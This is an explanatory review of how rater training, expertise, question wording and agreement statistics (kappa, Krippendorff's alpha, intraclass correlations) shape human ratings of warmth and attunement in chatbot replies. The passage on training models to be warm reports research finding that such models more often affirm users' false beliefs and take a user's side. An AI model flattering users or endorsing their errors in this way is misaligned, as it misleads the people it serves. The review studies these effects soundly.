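# How rater training and expertise affect judgements of warmth, attunement and other subtle qualities of conversation

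## Warmth, attunement and the people who rate them

Psychotherapy researchers and teachers of medicine have long asked observers to score how friendly a therapist or doctor sounds, whether they have understood the patient, and whether they notice when the patient's mood changes. Chatbot developers now use the same kind of rating to compare large language models, the programs that write a chatbot's replies, and to tune them towards replies that people like. The raters may be crowd workers hired online for a few minutes, psychiatrists, or the chatbot's own users, and they often disagree. Anyone who collects such ratings has reason to ask how much of the disagreement comes from training or professional background, because an hour of a psychiatrist's time costs far more than an hour of a crowd worker's.

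### What the words mean

Warmth is the friendliness, care and concern that a message expresses towards the person it addresses, though some researchers define it by what the reader infers about the sender. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) call a language model warm to the degree that its outputs lead users to infer positive intent. They draw on the stereotype content model, a theory in social psychology that treats warmth as a judgement about whether others mean to help or to harm. By contrast, in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) included a question asking raters whether a response expresses or alludes to "warmth, compassion, concern, or similar feelings". A stiff note from a friend known to be kind could lead its reader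 to infer good intent while expressing hardly any warmth. Raters who know nothing about the sender can more easily judge the warmth expressed in the words.

Attunement is how closely a reply follows the other person's feelings and needs as they change during the conversation. Psychotherapists use a similar idea, responsiveness, which *Exploring therapeutic responsiveness* describes as the therapist's ability to adapt to the client's current state. In general practice, Hansen, Guassora and colleagues (2024) reviewed 15 studies in *Relationally competent attitudes and actions*. They classed attunement among doctors' actions, along with offering support and using humour, and attention to emotion as an attitude. This is encouraging for anyone rating attunement, because an observer can see an action. Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) also look for observable behaviour in *AttuneBench*, a test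 of emotional intelligence in language models: picking up emotional cues, tracking shifts of mood from turn to turn, and adjusting tone and guidance when the user gives feedback.

Researchers use these terms loosely, however. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of chatbot support among people with suicidal thoughts and other mental health concerns, codes listening, mirroring feelings, reassurance and conveying care as "emotional attunement", and excludes only advice and interpretation. Much of that is warmth as defined above. Two studies of attunement may therefore have measured rather different things.

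Empathic communication is the broadest of the three terms. Kumar and colleagues define it as acknowledging and responding sensitively to a person's emotions, experiences and perspectives in order to make that person feel understood. They exclude empathy as a trait, meaning how well an individual can grasp what another person feels, because it is unclear what that trait would mean in a language model. A rater can judge whether words are likely to make someone feel understood without deciding whether the model understands that person.

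### An invented example

In an invented example, Mara writes to a chatbot: "My sister forgot my birthday again. I spent weeks planning hers. I sat by the phone all evening and now I feel stupid for minding." One reply accepts the feeling: "That sounds like a long, lonely evening, and after all the work you put into hers. It isn't stupid to mind." Another begins with the same words, then adds: "Your sister only thinks about herself, and she has been taking you for granted for years."

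Both replies are friendly and accept how Mara feels. The siding reply also endorses her account of who is to blame, and even goes further than she did, although the chatbot has heard from only one sister and has no information about why the other forgot. Endorsement here means agreeing with a person's account of causes or blame. It is easy to confuse with acceptance because everyday English uses "validate" for both. Some raters will find the siding reply warmer because it sounds loyal, while others will mark it down as unfair to the sister or likely to make the quarrel worse.

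This confusion matters when someone trains a model to be warm. Ibrahim and colleagues rewrote the model's side of real conversations in a warmer style, trained five language models on the result, and asked them factual questions. The warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a user's mistaken belief, and the effect was strongest when the user also expressed sadness. The beliefs were factual errors, such as that the Earth is flat, so the experiment does not measure how often a warm model would side with Mara against her sister. It does show that training a model to be warm can also make it agree more, even when nobody asked for that.

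### Why warmth is harder to rate than advice

To decide whether a reply to Mara contains advice, a rater looks for a suggestion, and neither reply has one. To decide how warm a reply is, or how well it shows understanding, the rater has to read the words, judge what the sender meant, and often imagine how someone in Mara's position would react. The wording of the question affects how much each step matters. Kumar and colleagues worked with four existing or new rating schemes, whose questions cover the content of the message, whether it "would make the discloser feel understood", and how much effort the sender put into writing it, which, like intention, can't be observed in a transcript.

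Their results fit this account fairly well. Three experts in communication rated 200 conversations in which one person described a trouble and another offered support. Agreement was measured with weighted kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, and each figure here is the median of the three pairs of experts. On questions about advice, the experts reached 0.77 in one scheme and 0.69 in another. Agreement was 0.53 on warmth, compassion and concern, 0.43 on showing understanding through paraphrase, and 0.29 on whether the response communicates an understanding of the other person's experiences and feelings.

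The pattern has exceptions. The same experts agreed fairly well (0.60) on whether a response would make the discloser feel understood, which is purely a prediction about someone else's mind. They may have been agreeing on a general impression of the response, because Kumar and colleagues also found that the ratings in that scheme overlapped heavily, and responses that scored high on "understood" tended to score high on "accepted" and "cared for" too. The experts also agreed poorly (0.28) on whether the language was fluent, which hardly requires inferring what someone else thinks or feels, so such inference is only one of several sources of disagreement.

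Attunement is also hard to rate because it develops over time. A rater who sees one message and one response has almost nothing to track, and the conversations in two of the four schemes usually contained only that. In the longest set, the typical conversation ran to 13 turns. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) includes a rating item for longer exchanges. An assistant scores low if it treats every turn as the same emotional state, and high if it acknowledges or responds to changes in the user's state, for instance as the user opens up or grows more upset. One conversation that earned full marks involved a lonely, retired widower who began guarded and ended in grief, and the assistant adjusted its replies as he changed. To score such a conversation, the rater has to remember how the user felt at the start.

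Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic, writing in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* that warmth and attunement resist reduction to a rating scale. That may be too strong. The experts in Kumar and colleagues' study agreed well on whether a supporter asked questions and encouraged the other person to say more, a part of empathic communication that leaves observable signs in the conversation. A scale seems to work where somebody has identified such signs.

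### Four kinds of rater

Crowd raters are lay people recruited through an online marketplace such as Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk. They usually get brief instructions and no practice. Trained observers, who can be students or clinicians, have practised a particular rating scheme with feedback until they reached a set standard.

A professional expert is a rater chosen for an occupation or a qualification. Jafari and colleagues asked three certified psychiatrists to score 360 replies that language models had written to mental health prompts. The recipient is the person the words were addressed to, which in the invented case is Mara. Lubrano and colleagues used recipients as raters. Eleven adults held 200 conversations with language models, then reviewed them turn by turn, answering yes-or-no questions about what the model had done and, separately, what they would have wanted it to do.

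These raters have different evidence. Mara knows whether she felt understood, and everyone else has to guess. A psychiatrist may know what tends to happen to people who get a certain kind of reply, which Mara may not. A trained observer knows what the scheme's authors meant by "warm", which can differ from what Mara or the psychiatrist means by it.

### Expertise and training

Expertise and training are different things, although the phrase "trained expert" combines them. In *Garbage In, Garbage Out?*, Geiger, Yu and colleagues (2020) examined how machine-learning papers describe the people who label their data, and recorded labellers' qualifications separately from their training. They counted something as training only if it was interactive, so that labellers could get feedback or discuss their decisions. They classed a video or a detailed written scheme as instructions, because it runs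 one way. In *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited*, Geiger, Cope and colleagues (2021) narrowed the definition of training to practice on the labelling task, with interactive feedback, before the main work begins.

Many experts are untrained by that standard. Two of the three experts in the study by Kumar and colleagues were senior professors of communication, one of whom had led hundreds of workshops on empathic communication, and the third was a junior scholar who had trained with one of the professors. The three received a brief overview of the rating schemes and answered the same questions as the crowd raters. Kumar and colleagues note that communication researchers normally have coders practise in repeated rounds until they reach a minimum level of agreement, so they regard their experts' figures as a lower bound.

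Lay people can have training without expertise. The crowd workers who labelled one of the four sets of conversations received up to an hour of training, with feedback on 100 annotations and spot checks afterwards. That is more than crowd raters usually get but much less than trained observers get, since they practise until they meet a set standard. The workers and the professors differed in both training and expertise, so a gap between their scores is not enough to show whether the workers lacked knowledge of empathic communication or practice with the scheme.

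Readers of published work often cannot tell whether the raters had training or expertise. Geiger, Yu and colleagues looked at papers on training software to classify Twitter posts. Of the 74 that had collected new human labels, 11 (15%) gave any details of how the labellers were trained. Sixteen reported labellers with some special qualification, but the definition was loose. Students counted as experts if the paper noted that they spoke both English and Hindi, or that they knew how people use emoji. The 2021 follow-up covered a much wider range of disciplines and found similar rates, with training details in 7 of 45 papers (16%) and a claim of expertise in 9. Geiger, Yu and colleagues were not very concerned by their low figure for training, because many labelling tasks need none, but the lack of detail is more concerning when the task is to rate warmth.

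Little has changed since those counts. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) audited 2,667 labelling and rating tasks in 1,603 papers from 2018 to 2025 on natural language processing, the field that builds software for handling text. The papers reported the raters' level of expertise for 86.5% of tasks and their training for 18.7%. Reporting was no better overall in papers on subjective and social uses of language, and studies that used raters to evaluate a model gave less detail than studies that built a dataset.

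A language model extracted the information for this audit, and its agreement with human readers was about as high as their agreement with one another. The three audits cover different kinds of paper, so the rise from 15% to 18.7% is not evidence of progress. Kunilovskaya and colleagues stress that raters may have been trained even if a paper doesn't mention it. But when a paper describes its raters as experts, readers usually can't tell whether those raters ever practised the task.

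### What the ratings are for

A rater can score a single reply on a scale, say 6 out of 7 for warmth, or choose the better of two replies. Each score is for a named quality, so a researcher can ask for separate scores for warmth and side-taking in each reply to Mara. A choice is quick and spares the rater from deciding what a 6 means, but an overall choice combines every consideration into one preference. If most raters pick the reply that takes sides, the researcher can't tell why. Lubrano and colleagues tried to address this by asking three targeted comparison questions about each pair as well as asking for an overall preference.

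Developers who tune a model on human feedback usually use records of such choices, known as preference data. As Jafari and colleagues describe the process, people compare pairs of replies, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts how good people would find a reply. The developers then adjust the dialogue model so that its replies earn higher predicted scores. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, omits the reward model and adjusts the dialogue model directly on the recorded choices. With either method, raters who consistently preferred replies that take the user's side would push the model towards giving such replies.

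Developers can also tune a model without comparisons, by giving it example replies to imitate. Ibrahim and colleagues used this method, called supervised fine-tuning, to make their warm models. Outsiders mostly don't know which mix of methods developers use for a commercial chatbot. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), the preprint of the same study, describes company practice as varied and opaque.

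The other main use is evaluation, in which researchers measure a model against human ratings. Lubrano and colleagues had eleven language models predict which replies the participants had preferred, and the best got 65% of the pairs right, compared with 50% for guessing. Increasingly, the rater is itself a language model, called an LLM judge, that is instructed to score replies in place of a person. One such judge awarded the full marks in the widower's conversation. Researchers commonly check LLM judges against human ratings, so the quality of those ratings still matters. According to a review cited by Jafari and colleagues, most of the major papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that uses a reward model, gave no figure in their methodology sections for how much the raters agreed.

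## How agreement between raters is measured

Even when a paper reports how much its raters agreed, the meaning of the figure depends on the statistic used. Raters disagree for several reasons, and the common statistics count those reasons differently, so the same scores can show very poor agreement on one statistic and perfect agreement on another.

### What goes into a score

Suppose two raters give the siding reply to Mara a 6 and a 3 for warmth. One of them may score everything high, or may have been tired, or the two may have different ideas of what warmth is. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, separate these possibilities with a model adapted from survey research and psychological testing, where researchers have long treated an answer as a true value plus error. In their first version, the score that rater i gives item j on occasion t is

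Yᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

Here μⱼ is the item's true value, which is the same for every rater. The item's difficulty, βⱼ, is the error that the item tends to cause in any rater. For example, a sentence about a bird in a cage that can talk leaves it unclear whether the bird or the cage can talk. The rater's stable tendency, ρᵢ, comes from knowledge, conscientiousness or a habit of favouring certain answers. A stable tendency to score higher or lower than other raters is called leniency. The last term, σᵢⱼₜ, is momentary noise, such as the effect of fatigue or distraction. For a yes/no label, the sum determines the probability that the rater gets the label right.

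Item difficulty, βⱼ, is the same for every rater, so it makes their scores more alike. If a reply is sarcastic and every rater misses the sarcasm, they will agree closely on a warmth score that is wrong, and no agreement statistic can reveal the mistake. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on labelling quality and interviewed ten researchers with experience of labelling projects. They accept agreement as one sign of reliability, meaning that a measurement can be repeated, but not as evidence of validity, meaning that it is correct. Raters who follow the same ambiguous instructions in the same way will agree whether or not they have understood the concept.

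The second version of the model drops the assumption of a single true value. Each rater now has a true value of their own for each item:

μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ

The added term δᵢⱼ is the rater's lasting difference of interpretation. A rater who considers loyalty part of warmth will give the siding reply a high score today and again next month. In the first version, at least one of the two raters who gave Mara's reply a 6 and a 3 must be wrong. In the second, both can be right by their own standards, and a rater makes an error when they fail to apply their own standard. For instance, a rater may believe that sarcasm is offensive but regularly fail to notice it.

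### A test of the two versions

Chew and colleagues tried defining a labelling error in two ways, as a departure from the consensus and as a label that its own author later rejected. They used existing data on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four people had labelled 500 pairs of sentences and explained each choice. Two months later, the same four judged all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written which.

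The main source of variation depended on how errors were defined. When an error meant a departure from the consensus, errors varied more between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's log-odds scale) than between raters (0.30) or occasions (0.22). When it meant a label that the rater later rejected, almost all the variation was between raters (1.19) and hardly any between items (0.05). The odds of a departure from the consensus were about nine times as high on ambiguous items, partly because the researchers had used the pattern of labels to identify ambiguity. Raters mostly stood by labels that others disputed, and their odds of rejecting their own labels were about a third lower on ambiguous items.

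A third analysis covered who accepted whose labels. Judges accepted about 90% of labels, and it hardly mattered who had written them (0.13). The judges differed a good deal in strictness (1.08), and the items differed nearly as much in how readily judges accepted their labels (0.97). Some pairs of people also accepted each other's labels more or less often than their general strictness would predict (0.48). Chew and colleagues conclude that the version with individual true values describes this task better.

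The evidence for that conclusion is rather weak. There were only four raters, and the largest component was strictness, which is closer to leniency than to a different reading of each item. The variance between items was about four times the variance between pairs of people, but it should be the reverse under the researchers' own criterion for individual truths. They also acknowledge that two raters may agree because they share a shortcut, or because specialists and novices form separate groups. The study is more convincing in showing that the components can be separated when the same people make repeated judgements. Few datasets include repeated judgements, and the sizes of the components could be quite different for warmth.

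### Percent agreement and kappa

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It is easy to understand but takes no account of how often they would agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement expected by chance depends on how often each rater uses each label. If two raters each call half of all replies warm, they would agree on 50% of replies even if they assigned the labels at random, with both choosing "warm" for 25% and both choosing "not warm" for another 25%. If each calls 80% of replies warm, random labels would match 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

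In each row of the following invented example, two raters label 100 replies and agree on 74. The rows differ only in how common the label "warm" is.

| Replies each rater calls warm | Both say warm | Both say not warm | Raters disagree | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 37 | 37 | 26 | 50% | 0.48 |
| 80 | 67 | 7 | 26 | 68% | 0.19 |
| 85 | 72 | 2 | 26 | 74.5% | −0.02 |

Some researchers regard this as a defect of kappa and correct for it. *Diagnostic Performances of an Occupational Burnout Detection Method Designed for Healthcare Professionals*, in which four raters looked for signs of burnout, used an adjusted version called Byrt's kappa wherever most ratings fell into one category. With two labels, that adjustment fixes chance agreement at 50%, so all three rows would score 0.48. But the drop in ordinary kappa is useful to anyone who needs these raters to find cold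 replies, because it reflects their poor agreement on which replies those are. In the bottom row, at least one rater called 28 replies not warm, and both did so for only 2 of them.

Weighted kappa extends the idea to scales, where a 6 against a 7 is a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 7:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average penalty observed / average penalty expected by chance)

Kumar and colleagues used quadratic weights, which make the penalty the squared difference between the two scores. A one-point difference has a penalty of 1, and a six-point difference has a penalty of 36. They contrast weighted kappa with the F1 score, a common measure in machine learning that treats one set of labels as correct and counts any other answer as a miss, however close. Their experts averaged an F1 of 63.9 out of 100 in a scheme with three-point scales and 32.0 in one with seven-point scales, but the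 mean weighted kappa was higher in the seven-point scheme, at 0.60 against 0.46. A longer scale gives raters more chances to miss by one point, and F1 counts each of these as a full miss.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Cohen's kappa compares two raters at a time. Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of raters and copes with missing scores, which suits projects where each person rates only part of the material. As Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it,

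alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For scores on a scale with equal steps, the interval version of Krippendorff's alpha measures disagreement by the squared difference between scores. It compares the observed disagreement, calculated from scores given to the same item, with the disagreement expected by chance, calculated from all pairs of scores across all items. Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. It falls below 0 when raters disagree systematically, and can do so by chance in a small sample.

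In Krippendorff's simplest example, two observers make a yes/no judgement on each of ten items. They agree on six, but alpha is only 0.095. The observers gave six "yes" answers in total but both said "yes" to only one item, so five of their six agreements were on "no", the more common answer.

Alpha also depends on how the distance between scores is defined. In another of his examples, four observers rate twelve items with some scores missing, and alpha is 0.74 if the scores are treated as categories, 0.82 if they are treated as ranks and 0.85 if they are treated as points on an interval scale. Hughes (2021), in *krippendorffsalpha*, reanalysed the same data as categories and found that leaving out one item, to which the four observers had given four different answers, raised alpha from 0.74 to 0.86. The 95% confidence interval for the full data ran from 0.46 to 1.00, so twelve items were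 too few to distinguish mediocre agreement from excellent.

### Intraclass correlations

An intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items. When every rater scores every reply, ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, divide the variance into three parts. Call them R for differences between replies, L for differences in leniency between raters, and E for everything else. Then

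ICC(2,1) = R / (R + L + E)

ICC(2,k) = R / (R + (L + E)/k)

ICC(2,1) is the reliability of one rater's score, and ICC(2,k) is the reliability of the mean of k raters' scores. Both measure absolute agreement, so differences in leniency between raters count as error. The remainder, E, combines momentary noise with the lasting differences of interpretation in Chew and colleagues' second version. If each rater scores each reply only once, the two can't be separated.

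Researchers have to estimate the three variances from the scores. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, give the standard formula for n items and k raters:

ICC(2,1) = (MS items − MS error) / (MS items + (k − 1) × MS error + (k/n) × (MS raters − MS error))

MS stands for mean square, a measure of spread from the analysis of variance. MS items reflects how far apart the items' average scores are, MS raters reflects how far apart the raters' average scores are, and MS error reflects the variation left after accounting for both.

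The choice between the two ICCs should depend on how the ratings will be used. If one person will score each reply in practice, ICC(2,1) is the relevant one, even if the reliability study had five raters. ICC(2,k) is higher whenever there is any error to average out, so a paper that reports it without saying so can make individual raters seem more reliable than they are.

### A lenient rater and a strict one

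Suppose rater A scores six replies 5, 5, 4, 4, 3 and 3 for warmth, and rater B scores them 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1. The raters put the replies in the same order, with the same gaps between scores, but A always scores them two points higher.

The mean squares are 1.6 for items, 12 for raters and 0 for error. With six replies and two raters, ICC(2,1) is 1.6 / (1.6 + (2/6) × 12), or about 0.29. For interval alpha, the squared difference between the raters is 4 on every reply. The average squared difference between any two of the twelve scores is about 3.64, so alpha is 1 − 4/3.64, or about −0.10. Other statistics give other answers for the same scores:

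| Statistic | Result for raters A and B |
|---|---|
| Percent agreement (identical scores) | 0% |
| Interval alpha | −0.10 |
| Weighted kappa (quadratic) | 0.25 |
| ICC(2,1) | 0.29 |
| ICC(2,2), the reliability of their mean | 0.44 |
| Consistency ICC, which ignores leniency | 1.00 |

Alpha is so low because it has no separate term for leniency. Hughes shows that interval alpha is the intraclass correlation for a model that contains only items and error, so a rater's leniency is counted as error. Weighted kappa is slightly higher because it calculates chance disagreement from each rater's own distribution of scores, so the two-point gap raises the expected disagreement as well as the observed disagreement.

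The formula in the last row of the table, R / (R + E), leaves out leniency. Researchers do not always make clear which kind of ICC they have used. *Inter-Rater Reliability of the Structured Interview of DSM-IV Personality (SIDP-IV)*, a study of diagnostic interviews with adolescent outpatients, describes its statistic as ICC(2,2), but the researchers chose the consistency option in their software and printed the matching formula. A and B would score a perfect 1 by that formula. Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both the consistency and the absolute-agreement figures when raters differ in leniency. A large gap between the two figures is a sign that raters do differ in this way.

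How much leniency matters depends on the decision. A developer who accepts only replies that score 4 or more would accept four of the six using rater A's scores and none using rater B's. But the raters agree completely on which replies are warmest, because a rater's leniency cancels when that rater's scores are compared with each other. For the same reason, leniency doesn't affect one person's choice of the better of two replies.

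Differences in leniency don't cancel when different people score the things being compared. Suppose A tends to score two points higher than B. If A rates one chatbot and B rates another that is equally warm, the first will appear two points warmer. Ten Hove and colleagues show that leniency affects comparisons more as the overlap between raters shrinks, and counts in full when no rater scores more than one item. Crowd projects often give each worker a small batch of replies, so a consistency figure from a few raters who scored everything can overstate the reliability of the main data.

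For a rater's leniency to cancel out, it must also be the same for every reply. A rater who is generous only towards replies that take the user's side will still favour them in a direct comparison. In the formulas, this selective generosity is part of E.

### When all the replies are similarly good

Every ICC has the real differences between replies in its numerator, so reliability falls when those differences are small, even if the raters are just as careful. Statisticians call this range restriction. Suppose raters are equally lenient and their remaining error has a variance of 0.5. If they score a mixture of cold, indifferent and kind replies whose true warmth has a variance of 2, ICC(2,1) is 2 / 2.5, or 0.80. If they score only replies from a well-tuned chatbot, whose true warmth has a variance of 0.25, it drops to 0.25 / 0.75, or 0.33. Their typical error is about 0.7 of a point in both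 cases.

The low ICC correctly shows that these raters can't reliably tell the chatbot's replies apart, but it doesn't prove that they don't know what warmth is. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, also warn that a low ICC may come from a lack of variety among the items, and advise using at least 30 varied items and three raters. The estimated variances are worth reporting with the ICC because they show whether a low value comes from large rating error or from small differences among the items.

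Alpha and weighted kappa have the same weakness, because chance disagreement is small when nearly all the scores are alike. This may partly explain why the experts in Kumar and colleagues' study agreed poorly on fluency. If almost every message was easy to read, they had little variation to detect. Range restriction is also a possible explanation to check when psychiatrists disagree about chatbot replies.

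### What counts as good agreement

Researchers often describe these statistics in words, but their scales differ, so an ICC of 0.45 can be called poor or fair. Koo and Li call an ICC below 0.5 poor, from 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, from 0.75 to 0.9 good, and above 0.9 excellent. *Nationwide validation of the CLEO tool*, a study of ratings of hospital pharmacists' interventions in Germany, uses Cicchetti's lower thresholds, under which an ICC is fair from 0.40, good from 0.60 and excellent from 0.75.

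The burnout study interprets kappa using the bands of Landis and Koch: slight agreement up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80, and almost perfect above that. Hughes applies nearly identical bands to alpha but notes that the right threshold may depend on the context. The CLEO study is much stricter with alpha. It treats 0.80 or more as high, 0.67 to 0.79 as moderate, and anything below 0.67 as poor, so an alpha of 0.65, which Hughes would call substantial, is poor by its standard.

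Kumar and colleagues consider such labels arbitrary and use the experts' agreement with each other as the yardstick. They check whether other raters reach the experts' median kappa across all questions, which was 0.58, and whether they reach the experts' level on each question. This is more informative than a general label because it accounts for some questions being harder than others. However, the experts' level is easy to match on questions they answer inconsistently, and any mistake they share becomes part of the standard.

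A single estimate of reliability can mislead, so Koo and Li advise judging reliability by the confidence interval. In their invented example, 30 subjects and three raters give an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 0.93, with an interval from 0.88 to 0.97. They describe this reliability as "good to excellent", although the estimate alone would count as excellent.

### What happens when scores are averaged

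Averaging several raters' scores reduces the error, as long as the raters err independently. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean of k raters when one rater has reliability r:

reliability of the mean = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The reliability of averaged ratings follows from the two ICC formulas, because averaging across k raters leaves R unchanged and divides the error by k. For raters A and B, r is 0.29 and k is 2, which gives the 0.44 in the table above. With a single-rater reliability of 0.30, three raters reach 0.56, five reach 0.68 and ten reach 0.81. Each added rater improves reliability by less, which matters when deciding how many to hire.

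Averaging across a large group can produce a stable mean even when individual scores are very noisy. *Measuring how motivation affects information quality assessment* used a game to collect ratings, and one group of 265 players scored six items for accuracy. A single player's score had an ICC(2,1) of only 0.31. The study reports a consistency ICC of 0.99 for the mean of the whole group, and its published mean squares give the same figure for absolute agreement. A second group of 265 players would probably have produced almost the same averages.

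Reliability measures how repeatable ratings are. It indicates their accuracy only if the raters' errors are independent and each reply has one true value that all the raters are trying to judge. Suppose true warmth varies across replies with a variance of 1. All raters share a mistake, such as overrating replies that take the user's side, which is unrelated to true warmth and adds a variance of 0.5. Each rater also has independent error with a variance of 1.5. One rater's reliability is then 1.5 / 3, or 0.50, because the formula counts variance from the shared mistake as if it came from warmth. With ten raters, the reliability of the mean rises to 0.91, but true warmth accounts for only 61% of the variance in that mean. Adding more raters could never raise that share above 67%.

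Averaging has a different problem when the true value of a reply differs from rater to rater. If half the raters find the reply that sides with Mara loyal and give it a 7, and the other half find it unkind to her sister and give it a 3, the average approaches 5 as more raters join. The average is then a precise estimate of the group's mean opinion, even though no rater thinks the reply deserves a 5.

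## How instructions, scales and question order change ratings

Raters on a project usually share the same instructions, list of questions and scale, so a poorly worded question can lead them all to make the same mistake, which agreement statistics can't reveal. Survey methodologists look for such errors by asking about the same thing in different ways. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which people answer differently depending on whether they are asked if the government should "forbid" or "allow" cigarette advertisements on television.

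### From question to score

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, point out that labelling data is much like filling in a web survey. They apply a standard model of how people answer survey questions. The respondent has to understand the question, search memory for relevant information, combine that information into an answer, and fit the answer to the available options. People can also go back a step, for example when the options change their idea of what the question means.

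A rater scoring warmth can go wrong at each step, starting with deciding what "warm" means, for instance whether it includes loyalty. A definition behind a link may not help much. Survey respondents tend not to read instructions or click on definitions, especially when they think they already understand the concept, as most people do with warmth. Eckman and colleagues recommend putting any definition in the question itself.

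When recalling what they need to answer a question, respondents who are saving effort may use only the most recent information that comes to mind. A rater who does this with a long conversation will score attunement only on the last few turns.

The rater then has to weigh, for instance, the kind opening of the siding reply against its attack on Mara's sister. Opinion questions are especially sensitive to context at this point, because people often have no opinion until they are asked. The wording of the question, the response options and the previous items can all influence the opinion they form.

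Finally, the rater has to turn a judgement such as "fairly warm" into a number. If only the ends of a seven-point scale have labels, each rater must decide what a 5 means, which probably causes some of the leniency described earlier. Raters may also change an answer to make a better impression. Survey respondents do this to avoid revealing something sensitive, and a rater might hesitate to call a reply to a grieving widower cold because saying so feels unkind. That could inflate empathy scores even when the rater has noticed that the reply is stiff.

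### Ways of saving effort

Answering carefully is tiring, and many respondents settle for an answer that is good enough, which survey researchers call satisficing. Some say yes to every yes/no question, and others give the same answer all the way down a grid, which is called straightlining. Straightlining may partly explain why ratings of feeling understood, accepted and cared for overlapped so heavily in the study by Kumar and colleagues, although this can't be determined from the scores alone.

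Respondents also learn which answers create more work. If a "yes" leads to follow-up questions, some start saying "no". A project that requires a written explanation for every low warmth score could therefore end up with few low scores. In *Improving Annotation Quality*, Beck (2025) found that people checking labels that had supposedly come from an AI system were less likely to correct an error if they also had to supply the right value. People who were more sceptical of AI checked the labels more accurately. Raters who review an LLM judge's scores may also leave errors uncorrected if correcting them takes more work.

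Examples in the instructions can help raters, but raters sometimes rely on them too heavily. If every example of a warm reply contains "I'm so sorry", they may overlook warmth expressed in other ways.

### Five versions of one labelling task

Kern and colleagues tested how much the layout of a labelling task affects the labels people give. They recruited 917 people in the United States through Prolific to label tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither, and randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the task. All groups read the same definitions and examples. Each person labelled up to 50 tweets, and in every version each of the 3,000 tweets got three labels per question.

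| Version | Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| B | Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| C | Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| D | All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| E | All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

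Raters gave the fewest labels of either kind when both options appeared on a single screen. The hate speech button came first, and some raters may have ticked one box and moved on, although they could tick both. Or seeing the two options together may have made them think harder about the difference. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and Kern and colleagues regret not including a version with the buttons reversed. In versions D and E, raters gave each label less often when it came in the second round, which may reflect fatigue.

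The labels for individual tweets also differed between versions. Kern and colleagues compared each tweet's majority label across versions and found a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.63 and 0.74 for offensive language and between 0.48 and 0.60 for hate speech. These figures exaggerate the effect of layout, because each version had different raters, and two groups of three people would disagree about some tweets even with identical screens. The overall percentages are better evidence of that effect, since each comes from about 180 randomly assigned people.

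The researchers then trained separate copies of BERT, a language model often used to classify text, on the labels from each version. They tested the models on 750 tweets held back from training, using labels from all five versions. For offensive language, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on offensive tweets and the accuracy on inoffensive ones, where guessing scores 0.50) was 0.77 for the models trained on version A and between 0.79 and 0.80 for the others. The differences were similarly small for hate speech, where balanced accuracy ranged from 0.68 to 0.70.

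The models' individual predictions differed more. On offensive language, the models trained on versions B to E agreed closely with one another (alphas of 0.86 to 0.90) but less closely with the models trained on version A (0.68 to 0.75). The choice of screen layout had therefore affected how the models classified new tweets.

Eckman and colleagues seem to claim too much when they cite this experiment as evidence that separate screens produce better training data. Four-fifths of the test labels came from versions with separate screens, which gives an advantage to models trained on labels from those versions. Kern and colleagues conclude that none of the five versions is clearly best.

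### The order of questions and items

*Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2022) had earlier found a larger effect of question order. Kern and colleagues report that raters in that experiment labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. The order made little difference to offensive language, which raters identified in 33.8% of tweets when that question came first and 35.4% when it came second. In the comparison of versions B and C above, reversing the order changed the hate speech figure by only 1.4 points. Question order can affect ratings, but researchers can't use the size of the effect in one study to correct another.

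The order of the tweets also had a small effect. In a follow-up described in Beck's thesis, raters became less likely to call a tweet hateful or offensive as the session went on. They may have got bored, or the worst tweets may have made later ones look mild. Eckman and colleagues note that the design couldn't distinguish between such explanations.

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn found in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* that the previous item can affect the next score in either direction. After a low-quality item, raters may score the next one lower because the bad impression lingers, or higher by contrast, so an ordinary reply could look warm after three cold ones. Giving each rater a different random order stops one sequence from affecting everybody in the same way, but each rater's scores still depend partly on what came before.

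### What may carry over to warmth

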